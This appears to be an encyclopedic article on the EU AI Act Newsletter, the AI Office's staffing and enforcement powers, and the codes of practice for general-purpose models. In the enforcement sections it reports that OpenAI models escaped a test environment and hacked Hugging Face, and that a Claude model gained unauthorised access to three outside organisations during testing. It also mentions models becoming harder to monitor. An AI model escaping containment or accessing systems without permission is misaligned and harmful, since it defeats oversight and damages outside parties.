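# The EU AI Act Newsletter on implementation, the AI Office and the delay debates, 2024 to 2026

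## The newsletter and the law it follows

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a free digest of news and commentary on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Risto Uuk writes it every two weeks for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies and lobbies on the Act. The Act sets duties for AI according to risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on a series of later dates. Much of the news since then has been about those dates and the documents that fill in the law's details. The rest has largely concerned the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models behind chatbots and coordinates the Act's implementation.

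### Author, history and readers

Uuk is FLI's Head of EU Policy and Research in Brussels, according to his Tech Policy Press author biography, *Risto Uuk*. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, where he studies how to assess and reduce systemic risks from general-purpose AI, and he previously researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. He therefore has a particular professional interest in the Act's rules for the most capable models.

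The newsletter predates the law. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covers 29 November to 12 December 2022, when the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the draft. Counting back at one issue a fortnight gives an estimated start in about spring 2022. The newsletter has remained roughly fortnightly, with 58 issues in the 120 weeks from #58 on 5 August 2024, four days after the Act entered into force, to #115 on 24 November 2026. Uuk marked the hundredth issue (*The EU AI Act Newsletter* #100) on 20 April 2026 by inviting readers to ask him anything in the newsletter's online chat.

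Each issue also comes as a recording from the narration service TYPE III AUDIO, usually seven to ten minutes long. The catalogue *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* includes episodes from as early as #52 (14 May 2024). By October 2026 the newsletter's home page was titled "Newsletter & Podcast".

Tech Policy Press reported that the newsletter had over 45,000 subscribers by mid-2026. A sign-up banner on FLI's website, above Uuk (2021) in *The AI Act*, still said "over 40,000" that year and called the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". Neither number comes with a breakdown, so the share of subscribers who make policy is unknown. The likes in the archive of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* give a rough idea of what readers respond to. Issue #81 (8 July 2025), titled "Pause the AI Act?", received 163 likes, while the next eleven issues received between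 11 and 24 each.

### How an issue is built

The first part of an issue normally summarises official steps, and the second summarises what other people have written about the Act. Each summary is a paragraph long, with a title, a link and the name of whoever did the original work.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) began with three official steps. The Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, met on 16 November and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The AI Board, where the member states sit, held its tenth meeting two days later. The Commission asked for comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain users of high-risk AI must complete before they use a system. The summary of this request is useful in practice because it gives the deadlines for commenting (15 January 2027) and for volunteering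 to test the template, as well as the date the duty begins (2 December 2027).

In the "Analyses" section that followed, Uuk summarised a *Financial Times* report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy on the EU's renewed push for a global AI pact, an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full, and an article by Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk gave no opinion in these summaries. They linked to the sources and attributed claims to them, saying that Moens and Foy "report" and the letter's signatories "urge".

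The first part was already headed "Legislative Process" in 2022. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) still used that heading on 24 August 2026, above an item on a meeting between the AI Office and the companies that had signed its code of practice, although the meeting was not legislative. By #112, on 6 October, the heading had become "Developments".

The new word fits better but is looser. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put two items under it, both POLITICO reports. In one, the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. In the other, the German MEP Axel Voss complained that enforcement of the Act was not at the level he would like. Press reports had also appeared under the old heading, where #101 (4 May 2026) led with POLITICO's account of failed talks on delaying the law. Anyone who uses the first part as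 a log of official acts has to check whether each item comes from an institution or a journalist.

### A publisher that also lobbies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is open about its double role. Every issue opens by naming FLI as the publisher. FLI also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has the text of the Act, a search tool and a questionnaire that helps companies work out their duties. According to a note at the end of #112, the site's most popular pages have more than 60,000 professional users a week. The site's *About us* page gives FLI's number in the EU transparency register, where organisations that try to influence EU policy sign up, and lists Uuk among the contacts for questions about FLI's recommendations on the Act. FLI's page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* offers both the newsletter and FLI's position paper.

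The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has lobbied on the Act since 2021, mainly over general-purpose AI. The Commission's first draft had no rules for models that can do many different tasks. In March 2022, FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) listed such systems first among ten topics. That May, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed to bring them into the law, and *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the proposal to FLI's supporters under the title "France backs major FLI position". IAPP's *Inside the EU's rocky path to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that FLI also wanted a broader definition of manipulation, which could have had a large effect on advertising and online platforms.

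The lobbying continued after legislators had settled the text. Germany's federal lobby register records FLI's aims. The Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) lists the aim in June 2024 as the regulation of general-purpose models. A later version of the same entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025), shows that by 30 June 2025 FLI wanted the code of practice for those models to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. Three weeks later Uuk reported the code's publication in #82 (21 July 2025). In 2026 FLI commented on the Commission's draft enforcement procedures, including in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Its *Policy and Research* describes the aim in Europe as "strong EU AI Act implementation", alongside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

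According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI received about €38.5 million in gifts in 2025, nearly all of it an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI declared no lobbying spending that year, but the declaration covers only lobbying of the German parliament and government, not Brussels.

The individual summaries read as neutral, but the publisher's views can still influence which items it summarises, and #112 is a fair test of this. Voss found enforcement too weak. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the *New York Times* described an AI Office short of staff and money. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra called for effective implementation. The other three items were Virkkunen's pledge, a parliamentary briefing on AI and crime, and a policy paper on how the Act fits with the EU's law on online platforms. None of the six argued that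 the Act is too demanding for companies, although many people in Brussels were arguing this in 2026.

Weak oversight was major news at the time, and an editor with no stake in the law would have covered it too, because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other issues give more space to the Act's critics. Issue #57 (22 July 2024), titled "Bad for Innovation?", covered start-ups' worries about compliance costs. Issue #19 summarised a complaint from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the draft would class ordinary smartphones as high-risk. In #96 (17 February 2026), industry groups asked for deeper cuts to the Act while civil society organisations warned against them. Uuk also occasionally reports his own views. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #78* (Uuk, 2025) led on 27 May with an argument he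 made with Sten Tamkivi, under the title "Cutting Red Tape". The digest is a good guide to what a given author argued but is less reliable on how opinion divides overall.

### Risk tiers and duties

The Act sorts AI systems into the four levels set out in the European Commission's *AI Act*, mainly by what people use them for. The top level covers practices that the law bans. The original text banned eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Legislators added a ninth ban in 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

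High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a field listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. Below this level, some systems have only transparency duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content needs a label. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no obligations under the tiers. The law does not cover military uses or scientific research.

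Most of the burden for a high-risk system lies on its provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that sorts applicants with it is a deployer. Importers and distributors also have duties. *What does the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Actually Say?* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) describes safeguards and liabilities along the whole supply chain. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells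 in the EU. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models fit badly into this scheme. Participants at a 2022 Mozilla event, which #19 summarised, pointed out that the draft followed the approach of product safety law, while a GPAI model has no single purpose by which to judge it. The final Act therefore gives providers of GPAI models their own duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than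 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer.

### The original timetable

The Act gave companies and authorities between six months and three years to prepare, depending on the rule.

| Date | What the Act of 2024 provided for |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
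| 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk rules (Annex III uses) and the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Providers of GPAI models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) covered the start of enforcement. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment in summer 2026 moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

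### The legal force of guidelines, codes and standards

Much of the Act is written in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, leaving the practical meaning to other documents. The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets the Act, but they do not bind companies or courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A code of practice is a voluntary document that GPAI providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. A provider that declines must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

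A company may ignore all of these and still obey the law, but it must then work out for itself what the general terms require and be ready to defend its answer to a regulator, which is expensive for a small firm. The timetable for high-risk systems was based on the assumption that the standards would exist before the duties began.

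## The European AI Office and whether it can enforce the Act

The European AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules for GPAI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. A company that makes a GPAI model can work out for itself what the Act requires, but it then has to convince the Office. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, not an independent agency, and Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, speaks for its work in public.

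### Founding and structure

The Commission created the Office before the Act became law, by a decision of 24 January 2024 that took effect on 21 February. Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, describes tasks that can conflict. The Office has to develop ways of evaluating general-purpose AI models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible breaches. It also has to speed up the use of AI in Europe and help the EU's economy compete.

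In June 2024 the Commission organised the Office into five units under its director, Lucilla Sioli. BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* dates the change to 16 June. By May 2026 the Office had six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Judging by their names, only two of them, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, work mainly on enforcement. The others cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The Office therefore has fewer people available for enforcement than its total headcount suggests.

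Uuk's early coverage was mostly about jobs and committees. The episode catalogue *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* shows that #54 (10 June 2024) led with a call for seconded national experts, officials whom member states lend to the Commission. Issue #67 returned to the Office's hiring. Issue #55 (25 June 2024) led with the first meeting of the AI Board, which was held six weeks before the Act entered into force.

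Issue #61 (16 September 2024) reported a controversy over the hiring of a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the job closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until 31 July 2026, two days before its main enforcement powers began. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

### Outside experts and informants

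Two advisory bodies support the Office alongside the AI Board. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, academics and civil society. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts and is more directly involved in enforcement, because it can alert the Office to systemic risks from a particular model. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members serve for two years, no country may have more than three, and most work in academia. They include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

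Uuk covered the panel in #64 (28 October 2024), when the Commission asked for comments on the rules for setting it up, and again in #73 and #80. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the year before its own enforcement powers began. The European Commission announced the members only on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

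The Office also planned to buy expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported in May 2025 on a tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots, for help with assessing the risks of GPAI models. Five lots each covered one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks

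The contractors for these lots were to model the risks, monitor how they develop and build evaluation tools. The sixth lot was for software to test models across many benchmarks, including when they act as agents. This work would let the Office check a company's safety claims.

People inside the companies can also supply information. Uuk led #91 (1 December 2025) with a tool for reporting suspected breaches directly to the Office. By August 2026 the Office had added a complaint form for anyone affected by an AI system it supervises, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and believe its provider is breaking the rules. The Commission promises to keep all these reports confidential.

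### Powers over GPAI models

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". According to a Commission FAQ summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), these dialogues are the Office's main tool and will, if anything, intensify after August 2026. If a dialogue fails, the Office can use formal powers, which #103 describes based on an article by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School.

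Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information. A company that ignores the request receives another, and then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to give access to it. Under Article 93, the Office can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, the Office can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

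Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The percentage is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law or the 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. But the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that comes with 27 national data protection authorities.

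The Office can rely on others to help it find problems. National authorities can ask it to act, companies that build on a model can complain about the provider, and the Scientific Panel can raise an alert, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explained.

The Office's requests became binding on 2 August 2026. The Act's new transparency duties started to apply the same day, and enforcement of those duties and of the bans began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

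### AI systems that moved to the Office

A model is the underlying technology, and a system is the product that people use. The 2024 Act left most supervision of systems to the member states. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in summer 2026, moved two groups of systems to the Office: those whose provider also makes the GPAI model inside them, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines, as defined in the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's own chatbot therefore comes under the Office, while a chatbot that a bank builds on an OpenAI model normally stays under a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the systems that EU institutions use.

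Member states were wary of this transfer. In early 2026 they debated what inspection powers the Office should have, as #96 reported on 17 February. The Council's negotiating text required a judge's permission for an inspection where national law demands it. It also kept the Office out of several fields, including law enforcement, border management and financial supervision. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described one draft as giving the Commission slightly less flexibility than the one before. Parliament wanted fewer exceptions. The final law keeps some, and national authorities stay in charge in those cases, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

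The case for moving work to Brussels was partly that many member states were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, had warned in #77 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that pay better.

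The Office's procedures for these systems were also unfinished. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on rules for its proceedings. The Future of Life Institute supported the draft's rules on limitation periods and access to the file, but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Uuk co-wrote that response.

The Commission also faces an internal coordination problem. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act, and a different team enforces each law. In #112 (6 October 2026), Uuk summarised a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface that the two teams link their risk assessments, since neither law covers everything the other does.

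### Staff and money

The AI Office had 60 employees in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had more than 125 by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026 Virkkunen gave a lower figure in a reply to a Polish MEP, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds.

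Other counts of the safety unit's staff are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 in late July, and the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarised in #112 put it at about 40 in September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting again at the start of August. Voss argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, and the whole Office still has fewer than that.

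Pay is one reason the AI Office struggles to hire technical staff. Its recent job adverts offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Transformer that these were good salaries in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" in AI. His criticism of the Office also featured in issue #95 in early 2026. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities.

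Transformer compared the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many roles, and it began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. The comparison is imperfect because the institute studies advanced models and has no equivalent law to enforce. But the Office has to do similar technical work and also run legal proceedings, which makes the difference harder to defend.

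Uuk was one of the critics in that article. He called the slow hiring "concerning" and said it was hard to understand why the Office was "much less ambitious" than its British counterpart. Transformer disclosed that FLI funds its publisher. Uuk also edits the EU AI Act Newsletter, so its items on understaffing come from someone who has taken a side on the question.

### The first four months of enforcement

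The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, about three weeks after it received them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how the developers protect models from theft by people or AI, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, although for a year the Act had required them to publish a summary.

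The Commission has spoken more forcefully than it has acted. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI companies on 11 September to "get their house in order". Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models if necessary. He overstated the Act's enforcement, because most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

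In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the Office was questioning. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk covered a further round of questions in #115 (24 November). The Commission asked how many safety incidents had taken place, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

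Voss found this response too slow, and said in #112 that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. His criticism carries some weight because he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Three weeks is quick for a first formal step by the Commission, but by early December it had still not opened formal proceedings against any provider.

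The open letter in #115 made a different complaint, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The record so far supports them, because the only formal steps the Commission has made public are requests for information, which depend on the companies' answers. The Commission has the legal power to test models itself but has not announced using it.

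### The Hugging Face incident

The incidents behind these questions show how far the Office's powers may reach. In one, OpenAI models that had left their test environment broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed another, in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The timing was awkward for the Office, which could not yet compel anyone to answer. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of it under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the post. A notice under the Act would suggest that OpenAI thought at least some of the Act's duties applied.

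Whether they did is uncertain. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argued in October that this put the incidents outside the Office's powers. They have a good case on a literal reading, which places an accident in a pre-release test outside the Act, however serious. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an escape has little in common with those.

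Other parts of the law suggest that the exemption is limited. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. According to the European Commission, providers must also notify it when they know that they are developing such a model, so some duties clearly begin before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. If the exemption covered everything that happens in a laboratory, the duty to manage development risks would have little apparent purpose.

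Stan named OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two models involved in the test. The exemption is a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test.

The Commission may be able to treat poor risk assessment, rather than the break-in itself, as the offence. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The questions in #115 fit this approach, since they cover how the companies assess risks and what they have changed. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies. If the Commission fines either company, that company can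 challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which could then settle how far the exemption extends.

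## Guidelines, the code of practice and standards

The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about duties that the Act states in a few lines. Companies have repeatedly had to wait for the guidelines, code of practice and standards that fill in the detail. The first guidelines came out two days after the rules they explain began to apply.

### Guidelines on the bans

The eight original bans applied from 2 February 2025. On 4 February the Commission published guidelines on them, which run to well over 100 pages according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The same month it published a second set on what counts as an AI system. The guidelines on the bans do not bind regulators and courts but are likely to persuade them, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Companies had six months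 to study them before fines became possible on 2 August 2025. Uuk covered the bans in #70 (3 February 2025), through an article in *Le Monde*, and both sets of guidelines in #71 two weeks later.

Much of the guidelines' text on the bans consists of examples of what is and isn't allowed. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or at school, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are getting angry. It may track customers' anger, but that use counts as high-risk. This distinction is harder to apply in practice because both voices are on the same recording.

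Whether the ban on social scoring applies depends partly on whether the data are relevant to the decision. A life insurer may not raise a customer's premiums based on unrelated spending data from their bank, but a motor insurer may charge drivers more if their in-car devices record speeding and the increase is proportionate to the risk.

The Commission had consulted on both documents in late 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies for the AI Office, and Uuk reported the results in #78 (27 May 2025). Of nearly 400 replies to the 88-question consultation, 47.2% came from industry and 5.74% (little more than 20 people) from citizens. Respondents wanted sharper definitions of terms such as "adaptiveness" and "autonomy", because a loose reading could bring ordinary software under the Act. They also raised concerns about the bans on emotion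 recognition, social scoring and real-time biometric identification. The breakdown of respondents doesn't show whose answers the Commission followed, and CEPS's analysis came out more than three months after the guidelines.

### Writing the code for GPAI models

Before drafting of the code of practice began, seven MEPs complained in a letter that the Commission planned to involve only model providers at first. Uuk covered the letter in #56 (8 July 2024). The MEPs feared that the companies would end up defining the practices by which the Office would judge them, and they wanted civil society involved. By September, nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals had asked to take part.

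Industry's first complaint was that a six-week consultation in the middle of summer was too short. On 8 August 2024, eleven trade associations, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, asked for at least two more weeks, and the Commission moved the deadline to 18 September (#59). The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, in which model providers disagreed with other respondents over how much to disclose about training data and how to assess risk.

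| Date | Step | Newsletter issue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary, held online | #63 |
| November 2024 | First draft | #66 |
| December 2024 | Second draft, after 354 written comments on the first | #68 |
| March 2025 | Third draft | #73 |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the final code, missed | #77 |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication | #82 |

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice. Among outside researchers, Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face thought the first draft's list of systemic risks focused on remote hazards and overlooked more immediate ones (#67). Academics at the Leverhulme Centre for Future Intelligence found the second draft much improved but asked for stronger external assessment of models (#69).

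The dispute over who drafted the GPAI rules resurfaced in spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 26 March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Uuk opened issue #74 with their warning five days later.

In May, issue #77 of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter summarised an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups found that model providers had their own workshops with the experts, and that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited. Some 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had more limited access and learned little about what happened in the workshops. Google, by contrast, had complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers.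 The Commission maintained that everyone had the same opportunities to engage.

The workshops gave model providers a channel that nobody else had, so the Commission's answer is hard to accept as it stands. This access doesn't prove that the companies influenced the code, and a code for model providers has to draw on people who build models. The process was wider than the one MEPs had objected to in July 2024, but it was still unequal.

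### What the code and the GPAI guidelines settle

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every GPAI provider that signs, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, not signing takes far more work than signing, because a company must then justify its own methods. Signing only some chapters was not yet an option in May 2025. That summer xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign at all.

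The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, rather than the code, set out which models the rules cover. They followed a consultation that Uuk had announced in #76 (30 April). The Commission uses them to guide its enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

The guidelines use 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute as a rule of thumb for identifying GPAI models, one hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Act's test is whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the guidelines exclude a model that passes the threshold but performs only one task, such as transcribing speech. In #83 (5 August 2025), Uuk put it too strongly by writing that models above the threshold that can generate language are "defined" as GPAI models.

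Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most firms that fine-tune a large model for their own purposes use far less.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help service launched in October 2025, says the existing definitions cover them. It adds that autonomy and tool use may determine whether the Commission designates the underlying model as one with systemic risk. Uuk summarised this answer in #109 (24 August 2026).

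On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the guidelines and the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The complainant also wanted the Commission to adopt the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU, and raised concerns about the rules for reporting energy consumption.

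### The rules in use

The Commission published the last of the summer's documents, a template for the public summary of a model's training content, on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers had to start publishing summaries on 2 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. By 15 September, critics were questioning whether OpenAI had met the Act's requirements, particularly on disclosing training data, and Uuk led issue #86 with the subject that day.

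The Act gives models already on sale two extra years to comply, but GPT-5 came out five days too late to qualify. OpenAI could have claimed the extra time only by treating GPT-5 as a version of an older model. No regulator could force an answer from OpenAI until the Commission's powers began in August 2026.

Other questions about the code go to the Signatory Taskforce, a forum the AI Office launched in early 2026 for companies that have signed the code. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors have begun to push ahead with unsafe models. The argument for these clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when similar ones are already available, so holding back would disadvantage only the careful company. The argument against them is that every company can use a competitor's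 conduct to justify its own, so the least cautious company sets the safety standard for all.

The Office told the meeting that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards, as Uuk reported in #109. This limits the exception but still accepts it in principle, and a company under commercial pressure may interpret "exceptional" more broadly than the Office does. The Office also explained how providers can analyse the way people use a model as part of monitoring it after release. It went over a copyright commitment under which signatories publish which web crawlers they use and automatically notify rightsholders of changes.

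The Commission used the same method for a second code, on marking AI-generated content. Work began in November 2025, and a first draft followed within weeks, drawing on 187 written submissions. Draft guidelines on the same duties came out on 8 May 2026, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026), less than three months before the duties applied. Such a code can decide important details, such as how to treat short texts. The Act requires AI-generated text to carry a machine-readable mark, and critics argued that watermarks make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters had discussed a cut-off with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words.

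### How a standard gets legal force

High-risk systems depend on harmonised standards, which take longer. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards for the future AI Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with one that matched the final law. The new request covers data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things.

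The two organisations have a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts by consensus. A draft then goes to public enquiry, when national members and other interested parties can comment, and normally to a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, only if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. The Commission described these steps in a reply to the Ombudsman on 12 February 2026. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work but do not vote or draft.

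### Why the standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. They have been difficult to write partly because harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well. Engineers can measure whether a toy burns, but how much bias to tolerate in a hiring tool is a political question.

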